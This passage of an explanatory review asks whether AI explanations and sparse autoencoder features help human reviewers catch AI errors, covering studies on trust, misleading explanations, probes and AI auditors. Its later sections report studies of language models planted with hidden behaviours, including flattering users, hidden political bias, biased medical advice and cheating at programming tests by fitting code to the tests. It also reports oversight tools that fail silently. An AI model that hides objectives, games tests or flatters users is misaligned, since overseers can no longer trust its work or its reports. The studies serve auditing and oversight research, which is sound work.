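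Researchers could test this prediction fairly easily, because Bogani and colleagues have published their materials and data. Another team could reuse the emails and replace the six boxes with the six SAE features that most affect a classifier's answer. One group would see those features, another the original concepts, and a third only the AI's answer, with the AI making the same mistakes for everyone. Giving all three groups the list of fraud signs would remove the advantage that the instructions gave to concepts. Drawing the AI's errors from many more than six emails would make the result less dependent on a few messages.

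## What misleading explanations do to trust and judgement

If a team replaced the six email concepts with SAE features, some of the descriptions on the screen would probably be wrong. No trial seems to have tested how a wrong feature description affects reviewers, so the evidence has to come from studies of other kinds of explanation, such as written reasons and highlighted words.

Many of these studies measure both trust and reliance, and a person can show one without the other. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while reliance is behaviour, such as switching to the AI's answer. A hospital needs its doctors to have calibrated trust, meaning that they doubt the AI more on the cases where it is more often wrong. An explanation that makes them more confident in every answer raises their trust without calibrating it.

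### What programmers trusted and what they followed

In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people with programming experience to accept or reject nine proposed changes to Python code, each with a recommendation from GPT-4o. For three changes, participants saw only the recommendation. For another three, they also saw a list of reasons, and for the other three, they saw the reasons plus highlighted code with a detailed explanation of each highlight.

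| What participants saw | Trust (out of 5) | Followed the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 67% |
| Recommendation and reasons | 3.77 | 89% |
| Recommendation, reasons and detailed explanations | 3.99 | 77% |

Participants trusted the version with detailed explanations most but followed the version with reasons most often. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant differences were that trust was higher with detailed explanations, and agreement higher with reasons, than with the bare recommendation.

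One statement in the trust questionnaire was "I can count on it to be correct all the time." Participants agreed with it most after seeing the detailed explanations, although the AI's recommendations were equally accurate in every condition.

Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations invite scrutiny, which may calibrate trust better. Every comment that disagreed with or doubted the AI's reasoning came from the detailed version. But the AI's recommendation always matched the software project's decision, so by that standard every override was a mistake. One participant noticed that the AI's argument seemed to contradict its recommendation, reasonably sided with the argument, and accepted a change that the project had rejected. Because the AI made no errors, the study can't show whether the same scrutiny would catch one. A programming mistake also made some code changes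 appear more often in some conditions than in others, so differences between the changes may explain part of the results.

### Whether feeling informed leads people to follow bad advice

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 participants to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more than 15,000 dollars, first alone and then with an AI's answer. About half also saw SHAP scores for the details that had influenced the answer. The AI was 98 per cent accurate on unaltered inputs, but the researchers altered some so that it was wrong half the time. On average, participants abandoned one right answer because of wrong advice and corrected 0.6 wrong answers because of right advice, so they ended with slightly fewer right answers than they started with.

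After the task, participants rated how transparent the AI was, how competent it was, and how far it was responsible for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues used these ratings to divide the link between perceived transparency and accepting wrong advice into three parts:

$$\underbrace{-0.255}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{0.796 \times 0.265}_{\text{through trust in its competence}} + \underbrace{0.664 \times 0.327}_{\text{through its responsibility}} \approx 0.173$$

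With competence and responsibility ratings held constant, people who found the AI more transparent (felt they understood it better) accepted less wrong advice. But they also tended to think it more competent and hold it more responsible, and both views were linked to accepting more wrong advice. These indirect links outweighed the direct one, so overall, people who found the AI more transparent accepted more wrong advice. They also accepted more right advice, and that overall link was almost the same size, at 0.174.

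This is weaker evidence against explanations than it appears, because the researchers assigned only the explanations at random. They measured trust and responsibility after the decisions, when someone who had followed the AI on several cars might call it competent to justify having done so. The correlation between seeing explanations and accepting wrong advice was 0.105, or about 0.3 extra mistakes per person, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200. The correlation between seeing explanations and trust in the AI's competence was no stronger, at 0.097. Trust and overreliance clearly went together, but the experiment doesn't establish that explanations caused either.

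### Wrong reasons for right answers

An AI can give a right answer with a wrong explanation, and a reviewer who checks only the answer won't find the fault. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of such explanations by asking 160 people to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants classified six buildings alone, twelve with one of four kinds of support, and then six more alone. The AI, GPT-4o, was right about every building. Its wrong explanations mentioned things visible in the photograph but tied them to features of another style. For example, it might correctly call a building Art Nouveau but cite its rows of evenly spaced windows, which suit a Georgian house.

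| Support during the main task | Correct with support | Correct afterwards, alone | Quality of written descriptions | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% | 46.3% |
| AI's answer | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% | 44.7% |
| AI's answer, correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% | 48.8% |
| AI's answer, wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% | 47.1% |

While the AI was helping, people with wrong explanations did significantly worse than people with correct ones, but not significantly worse than people who saw only the answer. Since the AI's answer was always right, their extra mistakes came from underreliance on the AI. Some may have noticed that the reasons didn't fit, since they could click a button to reread a description of each style. Noticing a bad explanation helps a reviewer when the answer is also wrong, but here it could only lead them away from a correct answer.

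Spitzer and colleagues were mainly interested in what people retain after working with an AI. They call their finding a misinformation effect, after research in which false information distorted people's memory of an event. They report in their abstract that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task alone, but their results support this only weakly. Working alone afterwards, people who had seen wrong explanations scored 63.3 per cent, close to the 65.4 per cent scored by those who had seen no explanations. The difference between the groups with wrong and correct explanations was not significant (p = 0.085). All groups that had used the AI did worse without it, and scores fell by about 23 points both for people who had seen wrong explanations and for those who had seen none.

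The effect is clearer in what people wrote when asked to describe and explain each style. Those who had seen wrong explanations scored significantly lower than those who had seen only the AI's answers (p = 0.046). A language model scored the descriptions, and its scores agreed well with those of two human coders. The people who had seen wrong explanations could still sort buildings by style about as well as others who had used the AI.

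A misleading explanation could teach a doctor in training something false, even when the diagnosis beside it is correct. Suppose a feature described as "night sweats" appears beside several correct diagnoses of heart failure, although it responds to notes about sleeping propped up on pillows. Each correct diagnosis gives a junior doctor another reason to believe that night sweats are a sign of heart failure. The hospital's records would show no errors, because every diagnosis she accepted was right.

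People can adopt an AI's wrong answers in the same way. According to Spitzer and colleagues, a medical experiment by Vicente and Matute (2023) found that people took on the error patterns of an AI that had advised them. Spitzer and colleagues also cite a bird-identification study by Morrison and colleagues (2024), in which wrong explanations led people who knew nothing about birds to rely on the AI inappropriately. A reviewer who doesn't know the subject can judge an explanation only by its tone and neatness.

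The trust scores in the last column are less informative. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations raise trust whether or not they are correct, but they report no test of the difference, and people who had no AI scored in the middle. A sham explanation would test their conclusion more cleanly than a wrong one, because it gives readers less to object to.

### Relevant words and hidden bias

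A true explanation can also mislead if readers draw conclusions from what it leaves out. ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds* describes an experiment by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl in which an AI read people's online biographies and predicted whether they were teachers or professors. Participants could override its predictions. Some saw explanations that highlighted words relevant to the job, and others saw ones that highlighted words related to gender.

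People overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted gender, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others. When the explanation highlighted job-related words, people often assumed that the AI had no gender bias and were less likely to override it. Neither kind of explanation made people more accurate than those who saw none.

An explanation that cites only job-relevant words doesn't show that gender played no part in a decision, because a word can be relevant to a job and also be more common in one sex's biographies. A list of SAE features makes it even easier to miss the influence of gender. The list leaves out most of what the model detected, and a feature described as "team leadership" might respond mostly to the way men write about it. An employer who sees "project management" and "team leadership" beside a rejected application may conclude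 that gender played no part, even if it did.

People may act on an explanation that reveals bias, if they look at it. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked participants to act as lenders, with an AI predicting which borrowers would fail to repay. Participants who learned from an explanation that the AI penalized women or non-White borrowers were more likely to override its recommendation. However, when participants earned a bonus for repaid loans, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. Harvard D3 reports that about 80 per cent of participants chose to see the risk scores and only about 45 per cent chose to see the explanations. Chan calls this wilful ignorance, and it decreased when the explanations were presented as purely financial. A hospital or employer can't assume that reviewers will open an explanation that might require them to reject a convenient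 answer.

### Explanations that match the reader's own reasons

Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, changed explanations deliberately to agree with each reader. Their 167 participants first made decisions without an AI, and the researchers estimated from these how much weight each person gave to each criterion. In the main part, participants made 50 decisions with an AI whose predictions never changed. Only the explanation varied, as a mixture of the AI's real criteria and the participant's own:

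$$\text{weight shown} = (1-\alpha)\times\text{AI's weight} + \alpha\times\text{participant's weight}$$

Suppose an AI that predicts income gives age a weight of 0.6 and education 0.2, while a participant gives education 0.8 and ignores age. When $\alpha$ is 0.75, the screen shows 0.15 for age and 0.65 for education. The participant sees her own main reason at the top, although the AI gave education a third of the weight it gave age.

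Participants did not know about the adjustment. When predicting incomes, they agreed with the AI significantly more often once $\alpha$ reached 0.75. When predicting whether someone would want a second date, their agreement rose at 0.25. Agreement didn't change significantly when they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, but they reported more trust and satisfaction. Closely matched explanations also made participants more uniformly susceptible to influence. Agreement includes accepting the AI's right answers, so the rise doesn't measure overreliance directly. But participants learned nothing new about the AI's answers, and any extra agreement came from reading a less faithful account of them.

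Designers of SAE displays could produce the same effect without changing any weights. An article may activate hundreds of features, and a reader with almost any theory could find five that fit it. If designers choose which features to show by asking doctors which ones look sensible, they are selecting for agreement with the doctors' reasoning. The list would still be misleading about what drove the answer, even if every description were accurate and every feature active. Ranking features by their measured effect avoids this, but the resulting list looks stranger.

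When asked afterwards about the reoffending task, 71.8 per cent of participants disagreed with adjusting explanations in this way, and 95.2 per cent said designers should disclose it. Fukuchi and Yamada (2024) nevertheless see a good use for the technique. In *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?*, they review their own trials of software that deliberately biases explanations to guide people towards better decisions. The software must first identify the better decision, and if it chose wrongly, it would push people towards the mistake.

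Explanations can persuade people even when they aren't designed to. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people labelled news articles with an AI's help. They tended to side with its explanations and grew more confident even when its labels differed from the reference labels. Explanations that cited explicit evidence of bias in the article influenced them most. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) compared two kinds of explanation for lending advice in a pilot study with 121 people. Overreliance was 62.0 per cent without explanations, 62.5 per cent with explanations based on input features, and 70.9 per cent with predicted outcomes as explanations. With about 40 people in each group, the 8.9-point rise over no explanation has a 95 per cent interval from roughly −2 to 19, so it may be due to chance.

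Most of these participants had no expertise in the task, but experience may not protect people. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on research with 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals. The research suggests that recommendations with explanations may lead to worse decisions than recommendations alone.

### Formats that people like

If a well-organized explanation is more persuasive, people may prefer formats that don't help them find errors. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested this with 50 people and six ways of presenting a language model's written reasoning: a bare answer, a simple chain of steps, a chain with a score for how many repeated attempts agreed with it, a plan followed by its execution, a series of smaller problems, and a general template applied to the case.

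GPT-5 wrote all the reasoning. The researchers started with 140 arithmetic, logic and factual questions and kept 27 for which GPT-5 reached the right answer in all six formats, so that participants compared formats instead of answers. They planted a single error, such as a miscalculation or a false premise, in each of 42 examples and asked participants to find it.

Participants preferred reasoning presented as plans or broken into smaller problems, but they were better at finding errors in simple chains of reasoning. They also flagged correct reasoning as wrong more often in the formats they preferred, and high trust went with little willingness to check. Extra headings and sections may make reasoning look more careful while giving the reader more places to look for a mistake.

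The comparison isn't perfectly even. On factual questions, the researchers planted errors in only two formats, the smaller problems and the templates, so the overall scores for these formats include a kind of task that is missing from the score for simple chains. To deal with this, they report results for each kind of task separately. The participants also knew they were looking for errors, unlike most reviewers at work.

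*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found a similar gap when 80 online participants reviewed answers to mathematical word problems. Reasoning designed around the user's needs scored higher for usefulness and ease of use than standard reasoning. It made no significant difference to trust, how accurately people judged the answers, or how likely they were to correct them.

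### A wrong description beside a right answer

In an invented example, a hospital AI reads discharge notes and flags patients who need a follow-up call within a week. It flags one man because of a poor kidney test, but the screen shows an active feature described as "patient confused about medication". The feature responds to the phrase "was advised to", which the ward's staff write more often about confused patients. The language model that described the feature saw the phrase mostly in notes about such patients, so it described the confusion instead of the phrase.

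The flag is right, so a trial that counted correct decisions would record a success when the nurse accepts it. But she spends the call going through the man's tablets and doesn't arrange another blood test. She had several chances to notice the mistake:

- **The note.** Nothing in it says that the man was confused. She may take this as a warning, or assume that the AI picked up something subtle.
- **The marked words.** If the display highlights "was advised to", she can see that the words aren't about confusion. She may still read them as a sign of it, because staff do give confused patients more advice.
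- **The example passages.** The strongest examples mostly do involve confused patients. A weaker one, about a man who "was advised to avoid lifting", would give the pattern away, but many displays show the strongest first.
- **Other patients.** The feature appears on most notes from this ward, but a nurse who reviews two cases a day may never see the pattern.
- **Switching the feature off.** If the software can do this and the flag remains, the nurse knows that she should look for another reason, even if she still believes the description.

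Typing new sentences into a test box would be the most direct check of the description. Suppose a feature with an accurate description responds to 90 per cent of the sentences that fit it, and one with a wrong description responds to 10 per cent. The nurse starts out 90 per cent sure that the description is right. She types two sentences about confused patients without using the ward's usual phrase, and the feature stays inactive both times. The chance that the description is right falls to

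$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1^2}{0.9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2} = 0.1$$

Typing two sentences is enough to reverse the nurse's confidence if the two results are independent. They may not be, because a short typed sentence lacks the context of a full note, a problem SAEfarer's users also had. She also has to suspect something before she types the sentences, and this description gave her no reason for suspicion.

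### Which safeguards people have tried

Researchers have tested one common safeguard, asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer, with mixed results. In the experiment described earlier, people did best after committing to an answer. But Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, found that an early commitment may not hold. Their 108 participants each answered 20 questions about planning meals for people with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. When participants were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their answer in 94 of 203 cases (46 per cent), about as often as they corrected themselves when they were wrong and the AI was right (200 of 481 cases, or 42 per cent).

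Overall, the AI's suggestions raised participants' accuracy only from 64.6 to 67.5 per cent, while the AI alone was right 77.5 per cent of the time. All participants made their own decision before seeing the suggestions, so the study can't show whether they would have done worse without that step.

Participants then saw each question a third time with one of six aids, such as a text explanation, the AI's confidence in its answer, or questions that prompted them to reflect. Accuracy rose significantly with the confidence display (p = 0.004) but not with the reflective questions (p = 0.302). The paper is inconsistent about whether text or visual explanations helped. Only 18 people used each aid, and any improvement may come partly from seeing the question again.

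A display could also show reviewers how often a feature's description fails. The AI's confidence is only loosely related to this failure rate, because it concerns the answer rather than the explanation. A useful figure for the nurse would be the share of notes activating this feature on her own ward that describe a confused patient. Matschak and colleagues propose a similar warning in words, that "the explanation may be imprecise in cases like this". They also suggest reminding users that the final decision is theirs and making them justify any change to their first answer. Their experiment tested none of these proposals.

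Counterexamples would help with descriptions that are plausible but wrong. Ma and colleagues used counterexamples to correct the descriptions of supposed reasoning features, but did not show these counterexamples to people making decisions. Putting the passage about lifting beside the description would warn the nurse before she suspected a problem, which the test box can't do. It would also give her more to read.

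SAEfarer and ConceptViz let users test a feature with their own text, but their user studies did not measure whether this improves decisions. The closest trials let people edit a bottleneck model's concepts, and about a third of participants never did. Testing a feature takes more thought than clicking a box to edit a concept, so busy reviewers would probably do it less often.

Any of these safeguards could make reviewers doubt a right answer because its explanation is wrong, as may have happened with the buildings. A trial should therefore pair both right and wrong answers with both right and wrong descriptions. It should also ask reviewers separately whether they accept the answer and whether they believe the description, since the nurse's best response would have been to keep the flag and look for a better reason.

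## Whether simpler aids or AI readers do better

The nurse might not need features if her software showed how confident the AI is in each flag, or a few past patients with similar notes. A confidence display raised accuracy in the study of diabetes meals, and similar photographs helped mushroom pickers more than concepts did. No trial seems to have compared either aid with SAE features, but a rough calculation shows how much features would have to add.

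Suppose an AI gets 20 of 100 cases wrong, and a reviewer has an hour to check its answers. Each check takes two minutes and catches any error, so she can check 30 cases. If she chooses them at random, she will find about 6 errors. If she starts with the cases where the AI's confidence is lowest, the same 30 checks might find 14. Features that cut each check to 80 seconds would let her check 45 cases, but the extra 15 would have higher confidence scores and might contain only 2 more errors. Features would help more if they exposed errors in high-confidence answers, which a reviewer who sorts by confidence may never reach.

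### Classifiers that read the activity directly

Researchers have compared features much more thoroughly with another simple aid, the probe, which is a small classifier that works directly on a model's internal activity. To build one for confused patients, the hospital would label some notes by hand and fit weights $w$ to the numbers $x$ that the model produces for each note. The SAE version fits weights $v_i$ to the activations of a small set $S$ of features instead:

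$$\text{probe score} = w\cdot x + b \qquad\qquad \text{SAE score} = \sum_{i \in S} v_i z_i + c$$

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made this comparison on the 113 yes-or-no tasks mentioned earlier. They chose as $S$ the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They tested whether a researcher with five ordinary methods would gain by adding the SAE classifiers. For each task, they picked the method that did best on one set of examples and scored it on another.

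With plenty of balanced training data, the researchers chose an SAE classifier on 14 tasks, but the average score fell slightly. SAE classifiers didn't help on average when examples were scarce or one class was rare. They did worse than an ordinary probe when some labels were wrong, and often when the test texts differed from the training texts.

One of those tests used the phrase "living room". The score was the chance of ranking a text with the phrase above a text without it, so guessing would score 0.5. A single feature scored 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on a French translation, because it didn't respond to the French phrase. A reviewer who read the description "mentions of living rooms" would have no reason to expect the drop.

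An earlier study found a slight advantage for SAE classifiers. It used each feature's strongest activation anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they tried the earlier study's method, the SAE classifiers won more often, but this stopped once the ordinary probes could also use the whole text.

| SAE classifier reads | Ordinary probe reads | Tasks where the SAE classifier won |
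|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Whole text | Last token | 19.6% |
| Either, whichever works better | Either, whichever works better | 8.7% |

These percentages would fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 tasks, but the paper mentions a sample of 60, so the direction matters more than the exact figures. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say they had wanted SAEs to win, but promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong method to compare SAEs with.

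In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a single task, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. They tested on unfamiliar requests, some disguised in ways absent from the training examples. An ordinary probe scored 0.999 on these. Classifiers that used one SAE feature scored lower, even after the team adapted the autoencoder to chat conversations. Classifiers that used five or more features nearly closed the gap but still did worse on unfamiliar requests. Some of the loss came from the autoencoder itself, since a probe on its reconstructed activity scored about 0.05 lower on unfamiliar requests than a probe on the original activity.

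Features did help the team find a fault in its data. One of the features that best separated harmless from harmful requests seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realized that only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected this before the comparison, so the ordinary probe also benefited from the discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in another dataset, where machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop, but they reached the same conclusion with an ordinary probe.

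### What these comparisons mean for a reader

In an online exchange about Google DeepMind's results, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiments did not test what SAEs are for. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not beat an ordinary probe, because a classifier limited to a few concepts won't necessarily handle unfamiliar text better. He thought a fairer test would let a person read the features and decide which ones the classifier may use. Neel Nanda, one of the Google DeepMind researchers, replied that detecting harmful requests matters in practice, and that a gap in performance suggests the features had not captured the concept.

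Marks's proposed test is closer to a reviewer's situation. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar, but a language model, not a person, judged which of eight features looked relevant. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the score on unfamiliar text by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the classifiers' scores had dropped when they moved to unfamiliar text. Marks also acknowledged that simply deleting gendered words worked well on a task where he and others had used features to remove gender bias from a classifier.

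Comparing classifiers overstates how useful features are to reviewers in one respect, because a classifier doesn't use the features' descriptions. One feature identified Italian subjects almost perfectly (0.989), but its automated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". That description would mislead a reviewer who read it but wouldn't affect the classifier.

Newer autoencoders have not changed these results much. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) presents a design that beats older ones on the SAEBench version of this test but improves only marginally on the 113 tasks. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial data with known features, probes reached an average F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder. The probes learned from up to two million correctly labelled examples. No hospital would have that many, so the gap would probably be smaller in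 practice. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) report that autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of the true features in another artificial test.

Some studies still favour SAE classifiers. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that one set of positive results came from comparisons with probes that read only the last token. According to the survey, this may not explain the whole disagreement, because the studies also used different models and data.

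A probe is therefore the better choice for a concept that someone can name and label in advance. But it gives the nurse only a number, and if most of the labelled notes about confused patients contain "was advised to", the probe may learn to detect that phrase instead of confusion. It also can't find concepts that nobody thought to label, so the argument for using sparse autoencoders for discovery still applies.

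### An AI investigator with 13 sets of tools

An engineer judging a whole model can also simply send it more test prompts. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with SAE features and other tools, using an AI investigator instead of a person. They planted one of 14 unwanted behaviours in each of 56 language models. For example, some models flattered every user, and others gave only positive feedback to people from one AI company.

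The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged that at least one guess was right. There were 16 runs for each model with each set of tools, or 896 runs per set.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used a helper model to write up to 100 varied openings, had the model under test continue each one as plain text, and gave the investigator all the results. Two other tools that generated many prompts at once reached 53.2 and 51.6 per cent. SAE features gave little benefit on any type of model.

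Sparse autoencoder features did help in one case. With chat alone, the investigator detected a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs on one model. With features added, it detected the bias in 8 of 16. The features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy. However, Sheshadri and colleagues picked this example from many, and two of the tools that generated prompts each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

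### Why useful evidence goes to waste

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools could produce relevant evidence without helping the investigator, and they suggest three reasons.

In two thirds of the runs, the investigator never used a simpler version of the text-continuation tool, which let it write its own openings. With this version, it succeeded in only about 15 per cent of runs on behaviours that the automated version reliably exposed. People are likely to leave tools unused too, since about a third of the participants who could edit a bottleneck model's concepts never did. Software can avoid this problem by running the test before the reviewer opens the case.

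The investigator also used better methods less when it had noisy evidence. When one tool gave it summaries of automated test conversations, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of these runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. It was better at detecting models that gave in to users' mistakes (41 of 64 runs, up from 17) but worse at detecting models that withheld information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60). Its overall success rate fell to 30.9 per cent. The volunteers who looked for foreign phrases in Diplomacy games may have made a similar mistake. A doctor with only a few minutes would also have less time for the chart if she looked at features.

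The third problem was that the investigator, a small language model, failed to draw the right conclusion from the evidence. It was examining a model that cheated at programming tasks by writing code to fit the tests. The SAE showed a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. An experienced programmer might have made the connection, so this problem may affect expert engineers less. It also matters less to an instructor with a flagged essay, who only has to decide whether the flag is right. But she still has to work out what a feature implies about the verdict, as the editor did with the story about the football club's debts.

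*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) provides some evidence on whether more informative output helps an auditor succeed. It tested 163 versions of a language model with a planted medical bias, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor tried to identify each bias, with or without SAE features and two other tools for looking inside the model. Without these tools, the auditor succeeded more often when the model mentioned the bias more often in its written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). The auditor was best at finding the racial bias and worst at finding one about age, so some of this correlation may reflect differences between the biases.

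Wang and colleagues don't report the same correlation for SAE features, so it is unclear whether more informative features would have made the auditor more successful. All three tools helped the auditor find the racial bias, but one of them, which steers the model towards honesty, made the auditor worse at finding the age bias. The features' descriptions came from real clinical text, which should have made them more relevant than general ones. A hospital can't assume from one success that features will reveal a different bias in the same model.

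### A stronger investigator and other autoencoders

AuditBench may understate how much features can help. It used one set of autoencoders, built for the original Llama model, which may have lacked features for the changes made by planting the behaviours. The investigator also received features from 50 fixed prompts and couldn't choose which texts to inspect, so a behaviour that appears only in particular situations may not have shown up in those features.

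The filtering could also have removed useful evidence. The researchers started with the 50 most active features on each token, which would be 50,000 entries if each prompt had 20 tokens. A language model then discarded features about grammar or formatting, along with any token whose features had no common theme. This could remove a single revealing feature that appeared among unrelated ones. Sheshadri and colleagues expect further work on the tools or more capable investigators to improve the results.

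Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested a stronger reader with different autoencoders and let it choose which tokens to inspect. They looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary use instead of planting it. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 model answered that a short function called with the values 10 and 2 returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The original names had therefore caused the mistake.

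The AI reader, Claude Opus 4.8, saw the conversation and a proposed change like this one, and estimated whether the change would alter the behaviour. When given SAE features, it could make up to five inspections of up to 32 tokens each, and saw descriptions of the 15 most active features on each token. Across 1,294 proposed changes, access to the features shifted its score by −0.005 on the scale used for the probes, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Allowing more or fewer tokens or inspections made no difference, and models from two other companies gave similar results as readers. Another AI model tried overnight to improve the instructions and settings, without success.

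The features influenced the AI reader's answers, but the tools misled it often enough to offset the cases where they helped. Karvonen and colleagues found that tool outputs usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. They measured this for a related tool that writes free-form descriptions of a model's activity, and found an explicit causal statement for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that mattered. A human reviewer has the same difficulty when she sees two accurate concepts and has to guess how they led to the answer.

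These results make it less likely that the small investigator or the single set of autoencoders explains the AuditBench result. They also suggest that planted behaviours may be easier to detect than ordinary mistakes, because a planted behaviour can activate concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt, whereas an ordinary mistake is usually caused by something in the prompt.

However, the reader already knew which change to consider, so the test couldn't show whether features would help someone think of it. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that this matters much. They took four cases in which the free-form tool had revealed the cause of a strange behaviour, and gave older language models only a description of the behaviour. At least 60 per cent of the time, the right cause was among the models' first three guesses. None of those cases involved SAE features or a search through thousands of texts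 for patterns nobody expected.

The method used to check the answers may help reviewers more than any of the tools. Without an autoencoder, the nurse's software could delete the poor kidney result from the note, rerun the AI and check whether the flag disappears. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a full investigation, with 10 to 15 changes to the prompt, costs one to two dollars, so the computing cost of one medical autoencoder would pay for at least 500 investigations. Deleting words can still mislead, since a note with two poor kidney results might keep its flag when either one is deleted alone. And for some questions, such as whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test, there may be no change to the prompt that isolates the cause. Karvonen and colleagues think tools that look inside the model are most needed for these questions, but nobody can check the tools' output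 in such cases.

### Who should read the features

Even if features contain useful evidence, an AI may be better suited than a person to reading them. The AI in Karvonen's test could request up to 2,400 feature descriptions for one question. At five seconds each, a person would need more than three hours to read them. An AI could read them all, test a description on new sentences before relying on it, and give the nurse a sentence or two.

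However, the AI's summary would add another place for errors. If the AI wrote "flagged because he seems confused about his medication", the nurse would not see the highlighted words "was advised to", which might have made her suspicious. A fluent summary may also be more persuasive than a list of odd phrases. If she reads the features herself, she can see how vague or contradictory they are, but she may stop after the first few or notice only those that fit her theory of the case.

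Research on activation oracles, language models that answer questions about another model's internal activity, shows two ways an AI reader can fail. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), some oracles stopped reporting a particular concept after further training, even though a probe could still detect it inside the oracle. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that on one model, the oracle's stated confidence was higher on average when its answer was wrong. Calculating confidence from the probabilities the oracle gave to a few fixed labels worked better. These oracles read activity directly instead of SAE features, but an AI that summarizes features could fail in the same ways.

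A little evidence comes from people doing this kind of investigation. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier auditing game in which three of four human teams found a language model's hidden objective. Marks, who worked on that game, later wrote that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to the SAE methods. Nobody seems to have compared people who read features themselves with people who read an AI's summary of them.

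Such a trial should include a group that reads summaries written by an AI given only the patient's note, without the features. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether the features had helped or whether any clear summary of the note would have done as well. The feature-based summary should also link each statement to the words that activated the feature, so that a nurse who reads "confused about his medication" can click to see that the feature activated on "was advised to".
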